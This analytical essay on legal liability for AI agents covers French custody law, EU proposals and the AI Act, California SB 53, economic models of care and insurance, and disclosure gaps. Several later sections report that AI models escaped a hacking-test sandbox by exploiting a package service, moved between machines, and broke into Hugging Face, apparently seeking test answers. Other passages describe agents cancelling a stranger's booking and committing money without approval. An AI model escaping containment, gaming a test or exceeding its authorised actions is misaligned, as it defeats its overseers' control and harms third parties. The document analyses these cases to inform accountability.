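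French law has two further obstacles. The courts have mostly reserved the division for things with a dangerous force of their own, and Vergès cites a 2010 ruling that refused to apply it to new technology without such a force. The courts are also reluctant to apply custody to intangible things, and Editions ENI points out that what an AI system does follows from its programming or training, not from the server it runs on. Belgium inherited the French rule and has expressly limited its version to tangible things since 2025.

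In 2012 Wagner called custody liability an "idiosyncrasy of French law", although the same article describes versions in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and the Netherlands. The two main projects to harmonise European liability law did leave it out. Their drafters thought that creating an unusual danger was enough to justify liability without fault, but that possessing a thing was not.

### From owner to operator in Europe

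The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies recommends strict liability for the *operator* of a technology in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The operator is the person who controls the risk connected with the technology's operation and benefits from that operation. The benefit requirement excludes an employee who watches a delivery robot for a wage, and the control requirement excludes a bank that only finances the robot. The German keeper of a vehicle comes close to this definition.

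The group recognised that a system may have two operators. The *frontend operator* primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The *backend operator* continuously defines its features and provides essential, ongoing support. If there are both, the one with more control over the risk should be strictly liable. In the booking case, the user was the frontend operator. Anthropic ran the model and could change it, so it fits the description of a backend operator.

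It is much less clear whether the developer or the user had more control. The Expert Group called control a variable concept, ranging from switching a system on to determining its results. It also observed that as systems become more autonomous, the people who define and update the algorithms may have more influence than the person who starts the system. This suggests that the developer had more control, but the developer could reply that the gym's other customers were not at risk until the user gave the agent access to the booking site.

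Fieldfisher's *Has the liability issue with AI been resolved* notes that the group proposed strict liability only for AI that carries an increased risk of harm to others, such as driverless vehicles and drones in public spaces. For other systems, it recommended duties of care. Operators should choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, while producers should design products that allow operators to do this and keep monitoring those products after sale.

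Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the report for covering too many technologies and for distinguishing between high and low risk in a way that could create legal uncertainty. The booking agent, for example, seems harmless when it books fitness classes but could do far more damage with access to a company's payment system. A Commission official told a parliamentary committee in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official position, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

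That October, the European Parliament took up the idea and asked the Commission to propose a regulation. Parliament's draft would have made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable, up to two million euros for death or injury and one million for property damage and certain other losses. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had taken due care, and they could not have argued in their defence that the system acted autonomously. Where a system had several operators, each would have been liable to the victim for the whole loss, so who had more control would not have mattered until the operators divided the compensation among themselves.

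The Commission did not adopt this plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept liability based on fault but made fault and causation easier to prove. It abandoned that proposal in 2025 to avoid making the rules on AI too complicated, according to Editions ENI. Europe therefore never adopted a general liability rule based on the operator. A July 2025 study, PE 776.426, argues for returning to strict liability for high-risk systems, according to the lawyer Vincent Fauchoux. For now, claimants have to rely on the new product liability directive and on national law, including the French rule on custody.

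### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closer to a control obligation than any of these proposals do, because it applies before anyone has suffered harm. It divides the main duties between two parties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither definition requires title, so a company that rents its software is a deployer just as one that bought it is.

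For high-risk systems, article 14 requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and avoid trusting it automatically. They must also be able to disregard its output and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

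Article 26 requires the deployer to use these means. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

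The EU's AI Act classes the use of software like Workday's to reject job applicants as high-risk. The software company has to let a recruiter see why the software ranked an applicant low and overrule it. The employer has to appoint a recruiter with the skill and authority to do this. An employer that appointed a trainee who could not overrule the software would breach article 26, even if the software never treated anyone unfairly. The fine can reach 15 million euros or three per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

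This division of duties between provider and deployer resembles the one between manufacturer and keeper in the German scheme for driverless vehicles, and it is more precise than the single duty of "proper oversight" in Ohio's HB 469. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so responsibility can shift with control over the design.

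The division is less convincing when an agent uses other companies' agents. Srinivasan observes that a deployer may not know which agents are working for it, and that no single company can see the whole chain of decisions. The employer's recruiter could stop the software the employer deployed, but might not be able to stop a background-checking agent that the software had already started.

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Even then, neither article would cover the booking case, because booking a fitness class is not a high-risk use and a man who books one for himself is not a deployer. The exemption for private users spares them duties they could hardly perform, but it also means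 that nobody has the deployer's share of the duties for a personal agent.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes duties only on developers. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the most powerful models reach. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenues above 500 million dollars. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model used inside the company evades oversight. In effect, each developer writes its own control obligation, and the state can penalize a company up to a million dollars for breaking its plan.

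These duties fall on whoever developed the model, regardless of who owns it. A developer that assigned its rights in a model to a subsidiary would still have trained it. Possession matters only because the developer must plan how to protect its unreleased weights. A thief who copied the weights, or an investor who bought them from a bankrupt developer, would not become a developer just by holding them. The rule is easy to apply because training on this scale leaves records and a company cannot undo it. Its weakness is that the developer may no longer have the weights.

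The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed another limit. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their usual safety filters switched off. The test environment was meant to have no internet access except through an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

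OpenAI had developed the models, held their weights and was running them, so a rule based on ownership, development, possession or control would have applied to it. Yet SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Developers have 15 days to notify the state of a "critical safety incident", but according to KQED this covers only incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Identifying the right company achieved little because the reporting duty was so narrow. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, still considers it strong but told KQED that the work is not finished.

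### Reading responsibility from the log

Laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 name the responsible party in advance. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes instead that courts work it out afterwards, from the record of what the user and the agent did. The proposal relies on factors that tort law already uses: who controlled the method, what the user authorised, who relied on whom, what each could foresee, and where the agent departed from its task. A court would examine the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions:

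1. Does the log contain a goal set by a human?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without asking for confirmation?

Yao applies the questions to a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. This was related to his goal, but he had never approved the method. Yao treats the user like the customer of an independent contractor and shifts responsibility to the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. If the agent had pursued an entirely new goal, Yao would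 hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The booking case would probably have the same result as Davos. Cancelling a stranger's place was a means to the user's goal, it affected a third party, and the agent could not reverse it. The missing confirmation step would count against the agent's designers, but they were a group of programmers giving away free software, and Anthropic could argue that it supplied only the model. Yao's proposal is therefore more useful for identifying the missing safeguard than for finding someone who can pay for the harm.

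The comparison with contractors also gives users a reason to specify less. Matthew Oliver warned of a similar problem in agency law. Yao partly answers this objection by counting a user's informed choice of an autonomous mode against them. That choice would not excuse a developer whose agent later defamed somebody.

The method depends on good records. Yao would require the developer or deployer that controls the logging to preserve them, and would let courts draw an adverse inference if the records are missing. That is fair to a company, but OpenClaw runs on its user's device, so the same rule could penalise a private user who had simply deleted a folder.

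### The case for title and the case for control

The best argument for assigning liability by title is that ownership is easy to prove. A court can usually find out who owns a ladder or a car without reconstructing who was doing what when the accident happened. Owners also know in advance that they are responsible and can buy insurance. Denizot quotes the French scholar Geneviève Viney, who saw custody liability chiefly as a way of deciding who must buy insurance and therefore thought custody should always belong to the owner. This rule would have prevented many of the lawsuits over who had custody.

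Ownership is also hard to give up. French law restricts how people may abandon their belongings, and an owner who hands waste to a contractor remains liable alongside the contractor for any damage the waste causes. In one case, a detonator injured a workman who was renovating an inherited house. The previous owner had used detonators of that kind to quarry stone in the 1930s. The court held the daughter who had inherited the house liable as the detonator's custodian, regardless of where it had come from. Some French scholars now speak of a "duty of ownership". Applied to AI, such a duty would stop a company from escaping responsibility for an agent by ceasing to look after it.

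Most of these advantages depend on features that AI systems lack. There is no public register of the owners of AI agents like the one for keepers of cars, and courts have not settled who has title to a model's weights. Unless a legislature creates a register, proving who owns an AI system may be harder than proving who was using it.

The argument for basing the duty on control is that it then falls on someone who can perform it. In Esmein's explanation of custody, the responsible person is the one whose prudence and skill could have prevented the accident. Ordering a holding company to supervise an agent it cannot see or stop does not improve safety.

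But people often argue about who had control after an accident. La Médiation de l'Assurance considered the case of a man who crashed his brother's car and whose insurer refused to pay, citing a policy exclusion. Although the man had been driving, the insurer had to prove that use, control and direction of the car had all passed to him. A similar dispute over an AI agent could involve a model developer, a toolmaker and a user, each with part of the evidence and a reason to say that the others were in control.

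A developer can also choose to give up control. It could stop being a backend operator by publishing its model and ending support, or limit its "manufacturer's control" under the product liability directive by building a product that nobody can update. A rule that reduces liability when control ends may therefore encourage companies to remove controls that make a system safer.

Legislators can reduce this problem by basing the duty on an act that cannot be undone, such as training a model, selling it under one's own name or putting it into use. SB 53 and the AI Act both do this. Under article 26 of the AI Act, the duty to monitor a system comes from using it, so a deployer that ignores its system breaches the duty rather than escaping it.

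The French presumption offers a similar solution for compensation. The courts treat the owner as the custodian unless the owner proves that someone else had taken control, so the victim does not have to investigate who had it. For an AI agent, a court or legislature could presume that both the person who started the agent and the company running the model had control, and let either rebut this with records. In the booking case, the gym's customer could then have claimed against the user or Anthropic without seeing any logs, and both would have had a reason to keep logs in case they needed to rebut the presumption.

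## Whether the owner is able and motivated to keep control

Presuming that a user or developer had control gives an injured person somebody to sue. The presumption prevents harm only if the user or developer can do something about the system and would lose money by doing nothing. Economists have a standard model for examining these two conditions. In the examples below, the owner is a customer who, like the user in the booking case, owns a device and the agent's files on it but only rents the model.

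### How much care is worth buying

Suppose two people can each reduce the risk of an accident. The owner spends *x* on care and the developer spends *y*. The chance of harm, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either of them spends more, and the harm costs *h* if it happens. Society as a whole does best when *x* and *y* make this total as small as possible:

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*

Each of them should keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

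In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 1,000,000 dollars of harm. The owner can lower the chance to 0.8 per cent by monitoring the agent, which costs 4,000 dollars a year. The developer can lower it to 0.2 per cent by fixing the underlying fault, which costs 2,000 dollars. If they do both, monitoring still prevents a fifth of the accidents that would remain after the fix.

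| Precaution | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Owner monitors | 4,000 | 0.8% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Developer fixes the fault | 2,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Both | 6,000 | 0.16% | 1,600 | 7,600 |

Monitoring costs 4,000 dollars and prevents only 2,000 dollars of expected harm, so a law that forced the owner to monitor would leave society worse off than if nobody took any precaution. The fix costs 2,000 dollars and prevents 8,000 dollars of expected harm. These results depend on the numbers. If monitoring lowered the chance to 0.3 per cent, it would be worth buying whenever no fix was available.

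The developer might make the fix even if the law placed the whole loss on the owner. The fix would save the owner 8,000 dollars in expected damages, so he would be willing to pay the developer 3,000 for it, and the developer would make a profit of 1,000. The economist Ronald Coase is known for arguing that people who can bargain easily will agree on the cheapest precaution, no matter who the law first makes bear the loss.

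Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that this works for AI. Experiments have not adequately confirmed Coase's theorem, and bargaining is harder when one side knows much less than the other. A developer cannot fully inform its customers about a system whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. The user in the booking case was also one of millions of subscribers and could hardly have commissioned a safer version of Claude.

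### Owners who cannot pay

Suppose the owner in the example has only 100,000 dollars. If the agent causes harm, he loses all of it but no more. His expected loss is 1,000 dollars a year without the fix and 200 with it. The fix is worth 800 dollars a year to him, so he will not pay 2,000 for it, however easy it is to bargain. He would need about 250,000 dollars in assets before the fix was worth its price. If the harm happens, the victim collects a tenth of the loss.

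Strict liability gives an owner with few assets no more reason to keep control than negligence does, because he has no more to lose under it. A company can put itself in the same position by running its AI agents through a subsidiary that owns very little, and a capped fund modelled on Roman law would have a similar effect.

Work Truck's *Automakers, Dealers Push to Revoke N.Y.'s Vicarious Liability Law* (2004) traces laws like New York's rule on vehicle owners to the 1800s, when hired coachmen and chauffeurs could not afford to pay for the injuries they caused, so the law held the carriage owners liable. The carriage owner had more money than the driver and could dismiss him. With a consumer AI agent, the person closest to being its owner is usually much poorer than the developer and has no say over how the developer trains the model.

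### Insurance

Insurance can make up for an owner's lack of assets. If the law required every owner to carry a million dollars of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least 10,000 dollars a year for the faulty agent but only 2,000 for the repaired one. Even an owner with no savings would then have a reason to look for a repaired agent, if the insurer could tell the two apart.

Dog owners already deal with insurers in this way. American home insurance typically covers dog bites up to a limit of 100,000 to 300,000 dollars, and the owner pays anything above it, according to Insurance Journal (2008). After a bite, the insurer may raise the premium or exclude the dog. Some insurers will cover a dog if its owner takes it to behaviour classes. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that the number of claims had stayed fairly constant while their cost rose steeply, and that two organisations that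 draft standard policies had written exclusions for dog bites. An owner whose policy contains such an exclusion has to rely on his own assets.

An insurer could similarly offer cheaper cover for an agent that asks for approval before it deletes anything. But the insurer would need to know which precautions work, and the developer has most of that information. If it charges every owner the same, careful owners gain nothing. The insurer could still press the developer to fix the problem by suing to recover its payouts, though German motor insurers have found such claims hard to win.

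### One fix for many copies

The case for the fix is much stronger when many people use the same model. Suppose a thousand owners run the agent in the example. Monitoring all of them would cost 4 million dollars a year and prevent 2 million dollars of expected harm. The developer would still spend 2,000 dollars on the fix, which would prevent 8 million dollars of expected harm.

The fix is worth 800 dollars to an owner with 100,000 dollars, so a thousand such owners would together gain 800,000 dollars from it. But none of them would pay the full cost of 2,000 dollars alone, and each would prefer to wait for someone else to pay. Only the developer could easily collect two dollars from every owner, and it has little reason to do so if it does not bear the losses.

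A fix could also make the agent refuse many harmless tasks. Every owner would then find the agent less useful, so the total loss would grow with the number of copies. In the example, the fix would stop being worthwhile once the loss reached about 8,000 dollars a year for each owner. Customers would notice this loss before the developer's safety staff did, which is a reason to let customers and the developer share information even if only one of them is liable.

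### Leaving the remaining loss with the manufacturer

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule they call "manufacturer residual liability". The operator, the person who uses the robot, pays for accidents caused by their own carelessness. A careless victim bears the loss if the operator was careful. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if nobody can show the robot was defective.

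Under this rule, the owner in the worked example would not be careless to skip monitoring, because monitoring costs more than it saves. The manufacturer would therefore expect to pay 10,000 dollars a year for each copy and would make the fix to reduce that to 2,000 dollars. The owner's 100,000 dollars would no longer affect that decision.

The rule differs from product liability because it covers what Guerra and colleagues call "design limitations", where a robot behaves badly in a situation that nobody foresaw. A court can judge whether an operator ignored a warning or skipped maintenance, but it has no good way to judge whether a manufacturer did enough research. A negligence rule would therefore rarely hold a manufacturer liable for doing too little. If the manufacturer pays for all remaining accidents, the court does not have to decide how much research was enough.

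The paper's mathematics shows how much research this would produce. Guerra and colleagues assume that the expected accident loss is *A*/*r*. Here *r* is the manufacturer's investment, and *A* grows with how much people use the robot, how often others come into contact with it, how careless they all are and how severe the accidents are. A manufacturer that bears the whole remaining loss will try to minimise

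*r* + *A*/*r*,

and it does so by investing *r* = √*A*. If operators use their robots four times as much, the best research budget only doubles, because one improvement makes every use safer. The exact relationship comes from a formula that they chose partly because it is easy to work with. The reasoning behind it is more general. They call research a "durable precaution", since nobody has to pay for a safer algorithm again each time a robot uses it.

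The rule creates a new problem because careful operators never expect to pay, so they will use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues answer that the manufacturer can record how much each operator uses the robot and add its expected liability to the price. This suits AI developers, many of which already charge business customers by the amount of text their models process. But the amount of text is a poor measure of danger. An agent that moves money may process less text than one that summarises novels, so the developer would have to charge according to what the agent can access.

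The main reason Guerra and colleagues give for starting with the manufacturer is that it can pass the cost on by raising its prices. An operator who bears the loss has no comparably easy way to make the manufacturer do more research. They argue that in a competitive market the safest robots would also be the cheapest, so buyers would choose them without knowing anything about safety. That is optimistic for the most capable AI models, because only a few companies sell them.

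They also compare their rule with law professor Steven Shavell's proposal to make the parties to accidents with automated vehicles strictly liable and have them pay the damages to the state. They object that a victim who receives nothing has no reason to sue. Under their own rule, victims receive the damages, but it still depends on victims knowing about the harm.

The rule works only if the manufacturer still exists and can pay. Guerra and colleagues recognise that a bankrupt company does not respond to the threat of a lawsuit. They suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or having inspectors withdraw its certificate. They also treat the manufacturer as a single body and do not address how its parts would share the cost. In the booking case, it would matter a great deal whether the manufacturer was Anthropic, OpenClaw's programmers or both, because the programmers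 may have had little money.

The analysis also leaves out robots that no human controls at all. If operators cannot affect the risk, only the manufacturer's incentives matter. An agent that works overnight without supervision is close to this case, although its user still chose its task and what it could access.

### Repairing the existing law

Herbosch thinks tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongs, needs only limited changes because it has already faced many of the problems that AI raises. For example, a patient who sues over a misdiagnosis often cannot prove that the right treatment would have worked, so some courts award compensation for the lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would extend that approach to people harmed by AI who cannot prove exactly what caused their loss.

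Herbosch's ideal rules are still demanding. They would let someone who never chose to deal with an AI system sue both the developer and the deployer. The developer would generally be strictly liable because it, unlike the victim, can improve the system. Deployers would be liable only if they were at fault, and those who knew more would be held to a higher standard. A doctor who uses a simple scan-reading tool after receiving full warnings would come close to strict liability. A passenger in an autonomous car would be held to a lower standard, because they could not weigh everything that might go wrong.

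Current law does not go that far. Herbosch points out that American courts would probably treat most bad AI outputs as design defects and ask whether the developer had acted reasonably. One proposed repair would classify inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict. Another would apply the test of a reasonable alternative design more rigorously and count leaving AI out altogether as an alternative. Calling these changes a "refinement" understates them, and the first stretches a category meant for faults in individual items.

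Herbosch is concerned that making developers fully liable might discourage them from building systems that benefit people who never pay for them, as when safer cars protect cyclists. Compulsory insurance or public subsidies could spread part of the cost. This concern matters little for an agent that books fitness classes, since nearly all the benefit goes to its user.

Herbosch notes that the existing negligence standard does not require owners to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. A statute that requires "proper oversight", like Ohio's HB 469, might remove that limit unless courts read "proper" to include it.

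Herbosch thus agrees with Guerra and colleagues on more than their conclusions suggest. Both would hold the person using the system liable only if that person was at fault, and both would leave much of the remaining loss with the developer. They disagree mainly over whether the claimant must still identify a defect. That requirement matters most when an agent causes harm that nobody can trace to a particular fault.

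### What an owner can observe, change and stop

The worked example assumed that the owner's monitoring would prevent a fifth of accidents. It may prevent fewer, depending on what an owner can do without access to the model's weights.

An owner can read the agent's messages and, if the tool keeps a log, the actions it took, but he cannot see how the same model behaves for other customers, which is often more informative. If each agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, an owner with one agent would wait a hundred years, on average, to see it fail. A developer serving a thousand such owners would expect ten failures a year, and so can discover a rare fault that almost every owner would miss, however carefully they watched.

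Owners have more power over the agent's surroundings. They can limit its access, set a spending limit, or have the tool ask before each deletion. These measures can be very effective because they do not depend on the agent behaving well. In the booking case, a tool that could only read the gym's timetable could not have cancelled anyone's place. But the user wanted the agent to make bookings, and the website may not have offered a way to permit that without also letting it cancel other people's bookings. He could also tell the agent never to interfere with other customers, but he would be relying on the model to obey.

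The power to stop an agent is useful only to someone who notices a problem in time. The user in the booking case learned of the cancellation too late. Approval steps solve this at first, but a person who has approved two hundred harmless actions is likely to approve the next one without reading it.

An owner who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it, and no developer can change it without his knowledge. But he still needs the skill to retrain it and enough examples of failure to know what to correct. For a private person or a small business, the legal right to alter a model may therefore have no practical effect on its safety.

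### Elish's moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examines what happens when the law expects people to control systems they can barely control. Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

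One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice because of automation.

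Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, find that airlines pay for accidents caused by autopilots, while the manufacturers have generally escaped liability. The manufacturers wrote careful disclaimers, fought claims hard and rarely settled, which produced favourable precedents. Aviation law treats pilots as responsible for whatever the autopilot does because they have a duty to monitor it and override it when necessary. An AI developer could follow the manufacturers' strategy by printing "always check the agent's work" in its terms of use.

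Operators can still be at fault under Elish's argument. Airlines train pilots for months and give them instruments and controls, so it is reasonable to expect a lot from them. The argument is stronger for a private user, who has no comparable training or controls. It also bears on Guerra and colleagues' proposal, under which a manufacturer avoids paying if it proves that the operator was careless. This rule gives the manufacturer a reason to build recording devices into its robots, which Guerra and colleagues regard as an advantage because it keeps operators careful. But the manufacturer would design the recorder, hold much of the evidence and gain from a finding against its customer. A fair version of the rule would give the customer the same access to the records.

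### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, was in the driver's seat.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving. They had also built in a one-second delay before the system reacted to an emergency, so that it would not brake for false alarms. In an emergency the car depended on Vasquez, who was looking down. The board concluded that she was distracted by her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road.

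The board also criticised Uber for poorly assessing risks and supervising its safety drivers, and for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that almost always works. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, so no court decided whether the company was liable to them.

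Vasquez only partly fits Elish's crumple zone, because watching the road was her job and she had a working brake pedal. But Uber decided how the software treated pedestrians, whether the Volvo's brakes would act on their own and how many people sat in the car. It had far more ways to prevent the death than she did, yet only she was convicted of a crime. In the Benavides case, a civil jury could divide the fault between the driver and Tesla. A criminal court has no equivalent way of giving a company a third of the blame, which is a reason to be cautious about attaching criminal penalties to an owner's duty of supervision.

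### Evidence on liability and care

The economic model predicts that people take more care when they expect to pay for harm. The best evidence for this concerns drivers. Between 1970 and 1998, many American states required drivers to carry insurance or adopted no-fault laws, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and lawsuits are restricted. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared road deaths across the states, using statistical methods meant to separate the effect of insurance from other causes. They estimate that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. They also find that deaths rose as more drivers became insured.

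NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary of the research, puts the first figure at about 10 per cent. It suggests that drivers who have less to lose may speed a little, drink before driving, keep older cars without air bags or simply drive more. Both figures support the prediction, but only for drivers. An owner who is at home can do much less to prevent a crash, and the study does not measure how liability affects such owners.

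Evidence about vehicle owners as such is weaker. According to *On the road again*, a study of insurance minimums and traffic deaths, Harless and Hoffer (2003) found that drivers of rental cars behaved much worse than other drivers. Ownership may encourage care, since people who damage their own cars have to live with the result. But people who rent cars may also differ from other drivers or be less familiar with the roads.

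The companies that stopped leasing cars in New York mostly could not supervise their customers. By May 2004, 19 car makers and every major retail bank had left the state's leasing market, according to Work Truck. The article describes an industry campaign against the liability law and does not show whether New York's roads became safer. It does suggest that an AI company might stop serving a state that made it liable for customers it could not watch.

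Dog bites should offer a better test because state laws differ so much, but the data are poor. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) counts about 36 American states with statutes that make owners strictly liable for bites. The others rely on the older common law or on narrower rules. *Dog Bites in Maryland and Other States* (Devadas, Razulis and Shulman, 2013) found that no national agency collects bite data and that some organisations count a scratch as a bite. Among the 13 states with figures for 2010, emergency visits for dog bites ranged from 71 per 100,000 people in Utah to 128 in Vermont. Those differences could reflect how many people own dogs or how readily they go to hospital, as well as the law. Maryland's highest court made owners of pit bulls strictly liable in 2012, which might have provided a useful comparison, but the report's Maryland figures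 end in 2011.

Researchers have studied bans on particular breeds more closely. In *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, Wyker and Gupta (2024) matched places with and without such restrictions, which more than seventy Missouri municipalities had adopted, by population, housing and estimated dog ownership. They compared emergency visits for dog bites from 2010 to 2015 and found no association between the bans and the injury rate. Wyker and Gupta both work for an animal-welfare charity that opposes breed bans, but a Canadian study reached a similar result. One explanation is that people identify breeds badly. Devadas and colleagues describe research in which staff at four Florida shelters labelled 55 of 120 dogs as pit bulls, while DNA tests found only 25. A law that imposed special duties on the owners of "dangerous" AI models would need a more reliable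 way to identify them.

The Canadian study, Clarke and Fraser's *Animal control measures and their relationship to the reported incidence of dog bites* (2013), also looked at enforcement. Reported bites ranged from none to 9 per 10,000 people across the municipalities, with a median of 1.9. Municipalities that issued more tickets to dog owners generally reported more bites, perhaps because they recorded more of them or because they were ticketing in response to a problem. But where ticketing was very active, reported bites were well below that trend. Clarke and Fraser think this probably reflects a real fall in bites.

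A comparison of towns at one time cannot prove that the tickets caused the difference. It is still the evidence that most closely matches a duty to control, because an officer can ticket the owner of a loose dog before it bites anyone, and the owner can easily comply by buying a lead. Similarly, a regulator could fine a business whose AI agent deletes customers' records without asking for approval, if the agent's developer had supplied an approval setting that the business could switch on.

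## AI systems that escape, are abandoned or have no known owner

A regulator can fine a business, and a victim can sue one, only after learning which one is responsible. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's servers, and for days the company did not know who owned them. The owner eventually came forward. Other systems may keep running after their owner has died or gone into hiding, and an AI agent can create other agents that its owner doesn't know about.

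### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company shut the agents out, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial service or was running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

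On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own and had escaped from its test of their hacking skills. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.

*The five-day gap*, Cameron's analysis for law firms, focuses on the time between the two announcements. Hugging Face used AI to analyse its log of the attack and learned what the agents had done, but not who was running them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, but confirmation had to come from OpenAI. Cameron points out that a victim in this position may have to notify insurers, clients and regulators before it knows whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a government or a laboratory running a test. Hugging Face was in this position for more than five days, because it had detected the intrusion before announcing it.

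The incident is good evidence that a system can have an owner whom nobody outside can identify. Hugging Face had no register for looking up the models' owner. For a time, OpenAI may not have known either. In a joint letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states wrote that OpenAI was unaware of the escape during the attack. OpenAI states that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Both accounts could be true, because KQED reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

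Hugging Face got an answer because OpenAI investigated and admitted what it found. A company more afraid of being sued might have kept quiet, and a private user might never have checked.

OpenAI also kept the power to switch the models off, and it later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model. Its account does not mention any copy of the weights leaving its servers. If an agent had copied its weights to a server elsewhere, finding the owner would not have been enough to stop it.

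### What OpenAI had to disclose

The break-in fell outside the reporting duty in California's SB 53. Lawmakers had considered a wider duty, but an amendment listed in a California Assembly committee's analysis limited some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

A wider duty might still not have helped Hugging Face. Developers have 15 days to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the text reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts these reports from California's public records law. OpenAI could therefore have complied with such a duty while Hugging Face was still looking for a criminal. *California SB 53* (2025) declares an intent to create more transparency, but in practice that transparency is towards the state. California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but according to KQED, no similar rule requires the developer of the model that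 did the hacking to go public.

A federal bill would leave a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. This is a full duty to control, but the Secretary could not enforce it without knowing whose model to shut down. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if these happened outside structured testing.

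In their letter of 3 August, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, covering the incident, any earlier intrusions by its models, its safety procedures and any concerns about its safeguards. They warned that a court could penalise the company if it did not. They also asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could control them. Preserving records is especially important for AI agents because the records may be the only link between an agent and its owner. But the attorneys general knew where to send the letter only because OpenAI had come forward 13 days earlier.

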